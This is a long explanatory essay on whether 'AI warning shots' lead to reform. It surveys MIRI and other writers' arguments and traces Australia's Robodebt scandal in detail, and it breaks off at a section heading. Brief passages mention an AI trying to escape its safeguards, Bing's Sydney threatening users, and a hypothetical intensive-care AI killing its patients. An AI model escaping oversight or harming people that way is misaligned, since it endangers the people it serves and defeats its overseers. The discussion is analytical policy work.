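# Do AI warning shots produce reform? The evidence from public-sector algorithm scandals

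## What is an AI warning shot, and how can government scandals test the idea?

An AI warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that falls short of the catastrophe people fear from artificial intelligence but could lead them to act to prevent it. The phrase comes from gunnery, where a ship or sentry first fires wide to make the target stop. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little about a danger that nobody has seen yet, but a great deal after a visible disaster that most of the world survives, and in debates about advanced AI the term usually implies this prediction.

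Incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are too recent to show whether reforms that follow them will last. Scandals involving simpler government software provide older evidence. In Australia, a welfare scheme known as Robodebt billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts, many of which they did not owe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls caused by faults in its accounting software. In 2020, British exam authorities used a formula to set grades for students who could not sit exams during the pandemic. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, most of them wrongly. Each scandal gave a government a public, well-documented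 reason to change how it automates decisions. How the governments responded, how quickly, and how long their changes lasted are evidence about whether warning shots produce reform.

### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI disagree about how much harm a warning shot has to do. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* distinguishes a broad use of the term, for any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow use, only for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. If operators caught an AI system trying to break out of its safeguards before it did any damage, the event would qualify only under the broad use. The government scandals fall in between. People lost savings, homes and in some cases their liberty, but the harm was far short of mass death.

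Definitions also differ on how much of a response an event must produce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a warning shot as an AI emergency that "causes the world to become much more aware" of the risks of advanced AI. In an earlier online debate, one participant set a higher bar, counting only events that would change the minds of half of the people who were then sceptical. A critic replied that COVID would probably fail that standard as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no future event would meet it for any danger to human survival. The first participant then agreed that events which persuade a tenth of the sceptics also deserve attention, as does a run of minor failures that persuades people gradually.

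A test of whether warning shots produce reform has to count any event that gave people a reason to act, whatever they then did. Definitions that include the response may suit forecasters, but in a test they would make every warning shot a success and exclude the failures. Some campaigners already use the term without requiring a response. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now and not to wait for "another warning shot", which implies that at least one has already happened.

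### The hopeful claim

One might expect a warning shot to produce reform because, according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, governments are often reactive by design, and officials struggle to justify rules against an abstract and improbable technical risk even when the expected benefit is large. After an incident, advocates can ask officials to respond to a failure that has already happened rather than act on a forecast. Pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight all look politically out of reach today, and the post suggests that many such measures may become open to discussion only after an incident.

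*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an everyday parallel. Its author knew that a habit was unhealthy but felt fine and carried on until a routine blood test at work showed high triglycerides (fats in the blood). The author then changed the habit almost at once, despite having learned nothing new about the risk in general.

Whole institutions can behave like this too. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are sceptics, but *Will there be warning shots?* includes two of the best examples of disasters leading to reform. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. American aviation regulators investigate every airplane crash exhaustively, and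 fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rocket engineers understood their machine well enough to find the fault, whereas AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. Even so, the cases show that disasters can produce lasting reform, at least where an organisation wants its technology to be safe and knows how it works.

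For governments and AI, the hopeful claim breaks down into six steps:

1. Harm occurs, early enough to leave time for a response.
2. People beyond those harmed notice it.
3. They blame AI, and not just bad luck or a careless official.
4. Governments act.
5. The action fits the larger danger, and does more than repair the system that failed.
6. The action lasts after public attention has moved on.

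The claim requires all six steps. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 26 per cent chance of happening (0.8^6). So a person can think each step is likely and still have little reason to rely on the outcome. Debate about warning shots has mostly focused on the first three steps, especially on whether a disaster would be vivid enough, but the scandals provide more evidence about the last three.

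### COVID as a warning that failed

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that now advocates an international halt to frontier AI development, made an influential case against the hopeful claim. Early in 2021 he had been advising people concerned with catastrophic risks to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological dangers, as a practice run for AI. The pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and, by his figure, killed tens of millions of people. It had also drawn attention to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or transmissible in the laboratory. Governments could have stopped this research easily, because few scientists did the dangerous work and public money often paid for it. Soares judged that the reformers had achieved almost nothing.

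Soares argued that gain-of-function research should be easier for governments to handle than AI. The economic interests behind it are tiny, while those behind AI are enormous, and the argument that a dangerous virus will cause a catastrophe is clearer and more concrete than the argument that AI will. If governments could not manage gain-of-function research just after a pandemic, he saw little reason to count on them to manage AI. He thought anyone more hopeful would have to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence after an AI disaster than they had in 2021. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares judged that gain-of-function research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide and that the subject had become more politicised, though they noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research.

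Several readers of the 2022 argument thought Soares had relied too heavily on a single case, since governments are large and uneven and can do well on a hard problem while failing at an easier one. One of them put the remaining hope at perhaps 10 per cent. Others listed successes, including the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the tracking of asteroids. One reply to that list was that governments find it easy to ban things few people want, and that the ozone-damaging chemicals had good substitutes, whereas AI is profitable and has military uses.

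One commenter pointed out that activists in other fields normally allow six to ten years to win a significant law, and cited the American law that lets Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, negotiate drug prices, which owed much to an eight-year, $100 million campaign. On that schedule, 2022 was too early to judge the response to COVID. A British commenter reported that, unlike Soares, they had found pandemic policy easy to influence. Others questioned whether a warning shot has to work through governments, since it might instead persuade AI companies to slow down or researchers to put more effort into safety.

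Soares's easy-to-hard reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but COVID is a less clear case than he allowed. Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so the public never agreed on a cause to legislate against. The absence of a ban may reflect that doubt as much as any general incapacity of governments. A fairer test would use more than one disaster, each with an established cause and enough years afterwards for a law to pass. The scandals come closer on all three counts.

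### Who decides that an event was a warning?

The essayist Gwern Branwen criticized the concept of a warning shot, arguing that the term describes a conclusion people draw about an event rather than something they can observe. He was responding to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. Some observers saw an early sign of a machine with hostile aims, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could patch. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously once there has been a warning shot therefore has not said what evidence would convince them.

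This problem is worst for near misses, because nothing terrible has happened. Some people conclude from the close calls of the Cold War that the world was lucky, and others that the safeguards held. Early failures of a dangerous technology also tend to look clumsy, and people get used to them. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance. Each small failure that passes without disaster makes the next one seem more acceptable, until there is an accident and investigators find many earlier signs that people had learned to ignore.

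One partial remedy is to decide beforehand how to interpret a warning shot. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed asking politicians or military leaders to agree that if a particular demonstration succeeded, something had to be done. This would at least stop people from moving the threshold afterwards.

Only half of Gwern's objection applies to the government scandals. People suffered, and courts or official inquiries documented the harm, so nobody can plausibly maintain that nothing happened. But people can still dispute what the harm was a warning of. A minister may blame a wrongful debt scheme on a mistake about the law, a harsh welfare policy, a botched IT project or a few bad managers. Each diagnosis leads to a different remedy, and only someone who sees a general problem with automated decisions has a reason to regulate them broadly.

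### Shocks favour people with a plan

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* how the public would learn of a disaster caused by AI. An AI system that controls intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on some other story or stopped listening. Elmore compares a prepared mind to a row of dominoes, where one event sets off a chain of conclusions. ChatGPT's fluency made her change careers because she had already worked out what a talking computer would imply, but it set off no such chain in people without that preparation. She concludes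 that the benefit of a warning shot will be proportional to the work that people put in before it.

A shock can also produce drastic action that has little to do with its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with them. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same risk with AI, because a system that fails clumsily enough for humans to recover will be much weaker than the systems they fear most. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might well argue that the world quickly needed better AI to defend itself against pandemics.

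Political scientists have studied the same pattern outside AI. A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that pushes an issue up the political agenda. A *policy window* is a short period in which three things coincide: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that is ready, and the political will to adopt it. A focusing event makes people recognise the problem and often creates some of the political will. The proposal has to exist already, because the window may close before a committee can draft one. The hopeful claim therefore assumes that an AI disaster will open a policy window and that the right proposal will be ready when it does.

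### Eight criteria

The fullest attempt to say in advance which warning shots would work dates from 4 August 2026, when the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post that also circulated on the discussion site LessWrong. It sets out eight criteria:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people understand now.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time for an effective preventive response.
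- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the event or its effects arrive within a short period, so that society experiences a moment and cannot get used to the change by degrees.
- Unexpected: it surprises its audience enough to make them re-examine what they believe.
- Attributed to AI: people see AI as the cause, whether or not it really was.
- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development, where some disasters would make them want more of it.
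- Response available: a well-formed and legitimate policy already exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

The team then graded several imagined disasters as pass, uncertain or fail on each criterion, leaving out the last because it depends little on the event. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It would probably fail on attribution, since a designed virus might carry no trace of the software used to design it. It would probably also fail on backlash, since governments would want AI for vaccines and surveillance. Cyberattacks on essential services do better on attribution. The team compared two real attacks from before there were capable AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline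 to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, and fuel shortages and panic buying followed across the southeastern United States. Disruption to daily life impressed people more than technical sophistication did. The team thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

The criteria are a useful checklist, but they cover only whether a response comes and whether it is the right kind, not whether it will still be in place ten years later. They also come from people who want governments to act now and so have a strong reason to discourage waiting. The team, Soares, Yudkowsky, Barnett and Scher all belong to MIRI, and Elmore campaigns for a pause. Their arguments may still be right, but most of the evidence in them consists of imagined disasters and a handful of analogies. Barnett and Scher themselves list historical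 case studies of "things like warning shots" among the research that the field still needs.

### Why government scandals are a usable test

All five scandals involved automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make or largely settle official decisions about people. This includes the common arrangement in which an official formally makes the decision but staff almost always accept what the software shows.

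ADM comes in two main kinds, and an agency looking for people who received too much in benefits could use either. With fixed rules, a programmer writes the test: if a person's income in the tax records is higher than the income they reported, send a demand for the difference. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and dispute it, but a mistake in it recurs in every case of the same type. With machine learning, a program derives a statistical pattern from thousands of old cases that officials have marked as correct or incorrect, then uses it to score new ones. If the officials were prejudiced, the pattern may reproduce their prejudice. It may also consist of numbers that nobody can easily put into words, which makes a wrong score hard to challenge. Frontier AI is machine learning on a vastly larger scale, but the scandals mostly involved simpler systems. Robodebt and the Michigan system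 relied chiefly on fixed rules, while the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to select applications for checking.

These cases are useful because they are well documented. The harm was large and can be dated, and people with legal powers to demand documents examined much of it: a royal commission in Australia, parliamentary inquiries in the Netherlands, a statutory inquiry into the Post Office, and auditors and courts in Michigan. Historians of AI incidents usually have to rely on company statements and press reports. The governments also controlled most of the systems that caused the harm, directly or through bodies that answered to them. They could switch the software off without defeating an industry or negotiating with a rival power, which makes the scandals an easy case in Soares's sense.

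These cases are a biased sample because a harm becomes a scandal only once people notice it. They can show how long the harm went on before it surfaced, but not how often automated systems hurt people without anyone finding out. Many of the victims were also poor or already suspected of fraud, and politicians may respond faster when a disaster hits voters they fear.

### Seven dates and a scale of reform

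Seven dates make one scandal comparable with another.

| Date | What fixes it |
|---|---|
| First harm | The system first produces a wrongful decision against a real person, pilot schemes included |
| First internal warning | Someone inside the organisation, or working for it, first puts the fault on record to a person with power over the system |
| Exposure | The harm first becomes widely known through the press, a court or an official report |
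| Stop | The agency ceases to make the disputed decisions; a promise to review them is not enough |
| Official finding | A court, auditor, ombudsman or inquiry establishes what was wrong |
| Redress | Refunds, compensation or quashed convictions first reach the people harmed |
| General safeguard in force | A binding rule on automated decisions across government takes effect, with a body able to enforce it |

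The time between any two of these dates is a lag, and different lags point to different failures. A long lag between first harm and first internal warning suggests that nobody was checking. If years pass between the internal warning and exposure, people in charge knew, or could have known, while the public did not. The lag from exposure to stop measures how quickly a government reacts once it can no longer claim not to know. The lag from exposure to a general safeguard in force is the most informative for testing the hopeful claim, and in some cases it has no end date because no such safeguard exists. The dates may not follow the order of the table. A court ruling can itself be the exposure, and an agency may start refunds before any inquiry reports.

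Of the seven, the first internal warning is the easiest to get wrong, because old memos can look like predictions in hindsight. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* gives some famous examples. Engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could damage the seals of the space shuttle Challenger; an American intelligence memo of 2001 flagged suspicious students at flight schools in Arizona; and several analyses predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The article acknowledges that not every warning justifies drastic action and that large organisations produce many of them. To count in the table, a warning must therefore describe the actual fault in writing, not just general unease about a new computer system, and be addressed to someone who could have acted on it.

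Measuring how much a government changed requires a scale of reform as well as dates, and this one has five levels. At the first, the agency stops one system and changes nothing else. The second is a programme-specific fix, which covers only the system or agency that failed, such as a new legal check on welfare debts. The third is unenforceable guidance for the whole of government, such as principles, advice or a public register of algorithms. The fourth is a rule that binds all agencies but is not yet in force, or has no body behind it with the power to investigate and penalise. The fifth is a general safeguard, which is binding across government, in force and enforceable. A law passed this year that takes effect in two years can reach the fifth level only when it takes effect.

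The scale excludes redress because redress repairs past harm without making the next automated system less likely to go wrong. It can still cost a government more than any other response, and it may matter most to the victims.

Durability needs a separate check because a reform can reach the top of the scale and later weaken. A statute may remain in force while the body that enforces it loses its budget, or a later law may exempt the agencies that most needed oversight. A reform counts as durable if it is still in force and funded, agencies still obey it, and no later law or practice has undercut it.

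## How did Robodebt work, and why did it take years to stop?

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The scheme pursued supposed debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, documented how the scheme worked and who had known about its faults.

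### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, many welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight (two weeks), and recipients reported those earnings every fortnight. The tax office held each person's total earnings from employers for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, Robodebt divided this annual total equally among the year's fortnights. It then checked whether the result was higher than the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If it was, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

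Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports earning nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
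| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings (26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the 10 per cent penalty that the department added to some debts would bring it to A$6,435. She owes nothing, but the debt appears because averaging has moved half her wages from the months she worked to the months she did not.

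The calculation gives the right answer for someone whose pay is the same all year. But people often claim benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about the problem in 2017, and recalled in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

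Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from debts worked out by hand.

### What automation removed

Before Robodebt, Human Services had used averaging only occasionally. When it did, staff usually had the recipient's agreement and some other reason to think the person's income had been steady. Staff themselves also reviewed mismatches between tax and welfare records, and the department had legal powers to obtain fortnightly salary records. Robodebt shifted most of this checking from staff to recipients. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 might have to find payslips from a job they had left six years earlier.

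Many people did not realise what the letters required of them. *Robodebt*, by the public administration scholar Don Moynihan, describes letters that gave no phone number for questions and did not state the period of the alleged overpayment. The letters directed people to a website with a long legalistic document, and anyone who clicked "Next" at the bottom without reading it closely admitted the debt and agreed to repay it. The department also treated silence as acceptance. It could then take the person's tax refund and pass the remaining debt to private collectors, who worked on commission.

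Treating silence as acceptance was especially dangerous because so many people did not reply. In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget planners had assumed. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from reaching her.

The fullest figures for the harm are in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), which draws on the Royal Commission's report. The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and the government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$2,200 a debt. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and the commission was confident that there had been other such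 deaths. The scheme also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it back.

### Officials knew before it began

The idea came from a compliance team at Human Services, which was under pressure to find savings. In June 2014 the team wrote that the law did not prevent the scheme, because it had misread a provision that allowed income averaging only in specific circumstances. Lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare law, advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by "smoothing" annual income might not be consistent with the legislation. Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in writing in January 2015.

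Human Services responded by changing how it described the scheme. Officials removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft briefing, and the statement that the plan needed new legislation. The version that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed on 20 February did say that legislation would have to change. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March said there would be no change to how the department assessed income, and the committee approved the proposal. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared.

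The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that a Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services at the time.

Robodebt is an unusual warning shot because early objections gave the people who could have prevented the harm a written account of the fault before anyone suffered from it. The dates below use the definitions set out earlier, so the first internal warning is the January 2015 message. The 2014 advice doesn't count because it had stayed inside Social Services.

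| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First internal warning | January 2015 | Social Services sends Human Services its legal objections |
| First harm | Mid-2015 | A pilot, then a larger programme from 1 July |
| Exposure | December 2016 | Widespread press coverage and public complaints |
| Stop | 19 November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income |
| Official finding | 27 November 2019 | Federal Court orders in the case of Deanna Amato |

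The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment in a class action, dates the use of the system from July 2015 to November 2019. About two-thirds of that period came after the public learned of the problem.

### Ministers defended the scheme

Human Services moved the scheme online in July 2016. In the weeks before Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, and the press ran many stories about people who received them. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body representing welfare charities, asked the government to suspend the scheme.

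Alan Tudge, the human services minister, changed some procedures but not the averaging or the burden of proof. The Royal Commission accepted that he wanted to make the system easier to use and that he believed a cabinet decision bound him to keep the system's main features. The commission also found that he had abused his power by using welfare recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

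Much of the public argument was about a misleading statistic. The department disclosed that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. Neither figure showed how many of the debts were real, because the 80 per cent included people who ignored the letter or could not find old payslips.

The department also avoided finding out whether the scheme was legal. In January 2017 its acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Later that year the consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme. The commission concluded that Campbell had decided the department should not receive it.

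### The Ombudsman did not test the law

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had written the 2014 advice. She now defended averaging as a "last resort". The Royal Commission judged that her new advice was wrong in law and a response to pressure from a colleague. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the scheme's legal basis, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice.

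Deception explains only part of this failure. On 1 March, after a second request, Social Services sent the 2014 advice, with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed its plans. The Ombudsman's office now had two conflicting legal opinions and a reason to ask a court or an independent lawyer which was right. Instead, it gave great weight to a letter in which the head of Social Services said, without having checked, that the scheme complied with the law.

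The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the Ombudsman's April 2017 report as finding that the scheme met legal requirements, but the Royal Commission thought the report had avoided the question of legality. The acting Ombudsman had left out a draft passage on the subject. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it helped the scheme's defenders deflect criticism. Human Services had partly paused the scheme when the report came out, but resumed it in full and cited the report in its defence.

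Much the same thing happened two years later. The Ombudsman's office drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality, and the new head of Human Services objected that it might prejudice a court case. She also wrote that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section.

### The department lost cases quietly

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions one at a time. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case using actual fortnightly salary records. The member was Terry Carney, the law professor whose later work supplies the figures above, so he was involved in the events he writes about.

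Human Services decided that it had no grounds to appeal, applied the ruling to that one person and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish such decisions and they did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal could have taken the question to a court, whose ruling would have been public and much harder to ignore. In 2018 a government lawyer noted that appealing another loss would make the issue public, and Social Services dropped its appeal. Human Services also failed to tell other tribunal members about its defeats. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the March 2017 ruling.

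When the department lost a case, it could give up that one debt or appeal and put the whole scheme at risk. The clearer it was that averaging was unlawful, the more reason the department had not to appeal.

Carney published his argument in a law journal in April 2018. The article worried some officials at Social Services, who commissioned advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm sent unfavourable draft advice in August. The department paid the firm but never had the advice finalised, and Human Services kept raising debts for more than a year.

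Parliament did not stop the scheme either. A Senate committee examined it in 2017, but Carney argues that such committees had neither the expert submissions nor the staff to uncover the legal flaw. A later, more forceful Senate inquiry called for a royal commission in its final report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), but by then the scheme had been closed for almost two years.

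### A court case ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated it within days, and the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In March the department's outside lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning, and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The department took five months to prepare the request. The opinion, which was against the scheme, arrived on 24 September, but the minister did not see it until 29 October.

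Deanna Amato, a local government employee, had meanwhile brought a second case with legal aid lawyers. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It conceded her case about a week before the hearing, and on 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that Centrelink, the agency that paid benefits, had spread her 2012 income over 26 fortnights. The court stated in its orders that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied that she owed the alleged amount. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and Holmes delivered her report on 7 July 2023.

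Australian courts can move faster than this. Carney cites a dispute over unemployment payments that reached a High Court ruling within months in 1977. He is more troubled that Robodebt ended only because it was illegal. He doubts that, under the arrangements of the time, anything short of a change of government would have stopped a scheme with the same false arithmetic but a valid law behind it. Robodebt continued for three years after its harm became public, and stopped only when the government faced a legal hearing it expected to lose.

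### Was it a failure of technology?

Scholars disagree about whether Robodebt was a technological failure. The sociologist Paul Henman argued in 2025 that it was not, and Carney groups his article with work that blames a public service too eager to please ministers. Carney thinks it a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making, since it mostly removed the human investigators from an existing process. Robodebt fits the broader definition used here because software largely settled the outcome for people who did not respond.

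Several facts support Henman's view. The software applied a rule that officials had chosen, and the rule would have been just as wrong if staff had applied it by hand. The scheme was largely manual in its first full year, and it had already greatly increased the use of averaging before the online system opened. In 2017 Tudge required staff to take a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging, but this did not help much because staff still had to apply the same rule. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, averaging contributed to between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations.

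The Royal Commission nevertheless called automation, and the removal of "the human element", a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described the software as extremely rigid, unable to depart from its programmed rules whatever the data suggested. Moynihan also treats the scheme as a failure of automation, but he defines automation broadly, as using data to set default decisions. His definition therefore includes the rule that treated a failure to respond as guilt. He adds that frontline staff had noticed the errors in early 2016, and that a system designed to save on staff gives managers a reason to ignore them.

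These accounts are compatible if we separate the error from its scale. People chose a false assumption and hid the legal advice against it. Automation then let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. Investigators working through payslips would have been slower and would have caught many of the mistakes. Henman persuasively explains why the scheme began and survived, but not why it reached so many people.

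A government that blames only its officials has little reason to regulate automated decisions in every agency. The Royal Commission blamed both the officials and the automation, but wrote far more about the officials. Only two of its 57 recommendations came under the heading of automated decision-making, and both asked the government to "consider" acting.

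## What did Australia change after Robodebt, and has it lasted?

Australia repaid or cancelled the unlawful debts, changed how its welfare agency treats debtors, and replaced the tribunal whose rulings officials had ignored. It has not adopted the general rules for automated decisions that the Royal Commission suggested in 2023. Since then, federal departments have introduced or kept running automated systems that have some of Robodebt's faults.

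### Redress took eleven years

The first class action ended in 2020 with a settlement that iTnews valued at A$1.8 billion. Nearly all of that was wrongly claimed money that the government refunded or stopped demanding. An appeal followed on the ground that the compensation was inadequate. The government offered another A$475 million in September 2025, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, about eleven years after the pilot scheme. The A$475 million would come to about A$900 each if shared equally among the 526,000 people with unfounded debts. Carney puts the full cost of the second settlement at A$548.5 million and the total bill at A$2.4 billion, about six times what the scheme saved.

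### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

Officials also waited years to learn whether they would face any penalty. In November 2023 The Canberra Times reported that the Public Service Commission had opened inquiries into 16 current and former public servants. The commission finished them in 2024, after a change in the law allowed it to hold former agency heads to account for breaching the public service's code of conduct.

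The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. As Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, the NACC thought the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct. It also said it could not punish anyone or recommend anything new. After the inspector who oversees it told it to reconsider, the NACC opened an investigation in April 2025, 21 months after the referral.

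The NACC (2026) published its report on 11 March 2026 and classed the deception by two officials as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because it had too little evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court. Prosecutors could not use the key admissions, which had come during the NACC's own investigation.

The NACC made no recommendations, reasoning that the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these should prevent the same kind of corruption. Those changes may stop officials from misleading their colleagues, but they don't address automation. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, made this point on the day the report came out, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), and called for stronger regulation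 of automated decisions in government.

### Why some people count 56 recommendations and others 57

On 13 November 2023 the Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, every recommendation it counted in the Royal Commission's report. Its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number as 56, and ministers repeated that figure in March 2026. But iTnews had counted 57 when the Royal Commission reported, and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) was still asking the government to carry out "all 57" two years later.

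The extra recommendation is almost certainly the Royal Commission's call to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. HR Career's *Robodebt report prompts change* reported that the government rejected it while agreeing to the other 56, and Carney also describes it as rejected. The claim to have accepted every recommendation is therefore true only if this one is not counted.

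The refusal matters because secrecy about how Robodebt worked hampered even the experienced lawyers who challenged it in court. Carney points out that a future government could still keep the workings of a similar scheme from the public if it described them only in cabinet papers.

### The welfare agency became kinder to debtors

Services Australia, formerly Human Services, had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was responsible for by late 2024, according to the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. It stopped using private debt collectors in April 2023. It also began to consider how much a person could afford to repay, and people can now arrange repayments online and pause them during a crisis. The agency hired 130 more permanent social workers, gave community lawyers a direct channel to its staff and trained its own lawyers in legal ethics.

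Most of these reforms help people who already have a debt, and few would stop software from generating false debts. The unfinished recommendation came closest to that, because it concerned matching welfare records with tax data. BTW Media reported that the government's March 2026 progress update still listed work on data governance as ongoing.

The CPSU, the main public service union, doubted from the start that the money matched the promises. The government had set aside A$22.1 million over four years for its response, on top of much larger sums for frontline services. The CPSU noted in *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report* that the government had accepted seven recommendations only in principle.

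One of the seven was marked as implemented although the government did not adopt it in full. In 2015 officials had removed the warning about legislation from the papers that went to ministers, so the Royal Commission wanted every new budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law and to attach any legal advice on that question. The government adopted the first idea. On the second, it said that short summaries would help ministers more than full copies of the advice. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) nevertheless marks both as implemented. A summary written by the department that wants the policy is easier to soften than the advice itself. As a partial safeguard, proposals must now state whether the government's own law firm has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.

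### A new tribunal and a bolder Ombudsman

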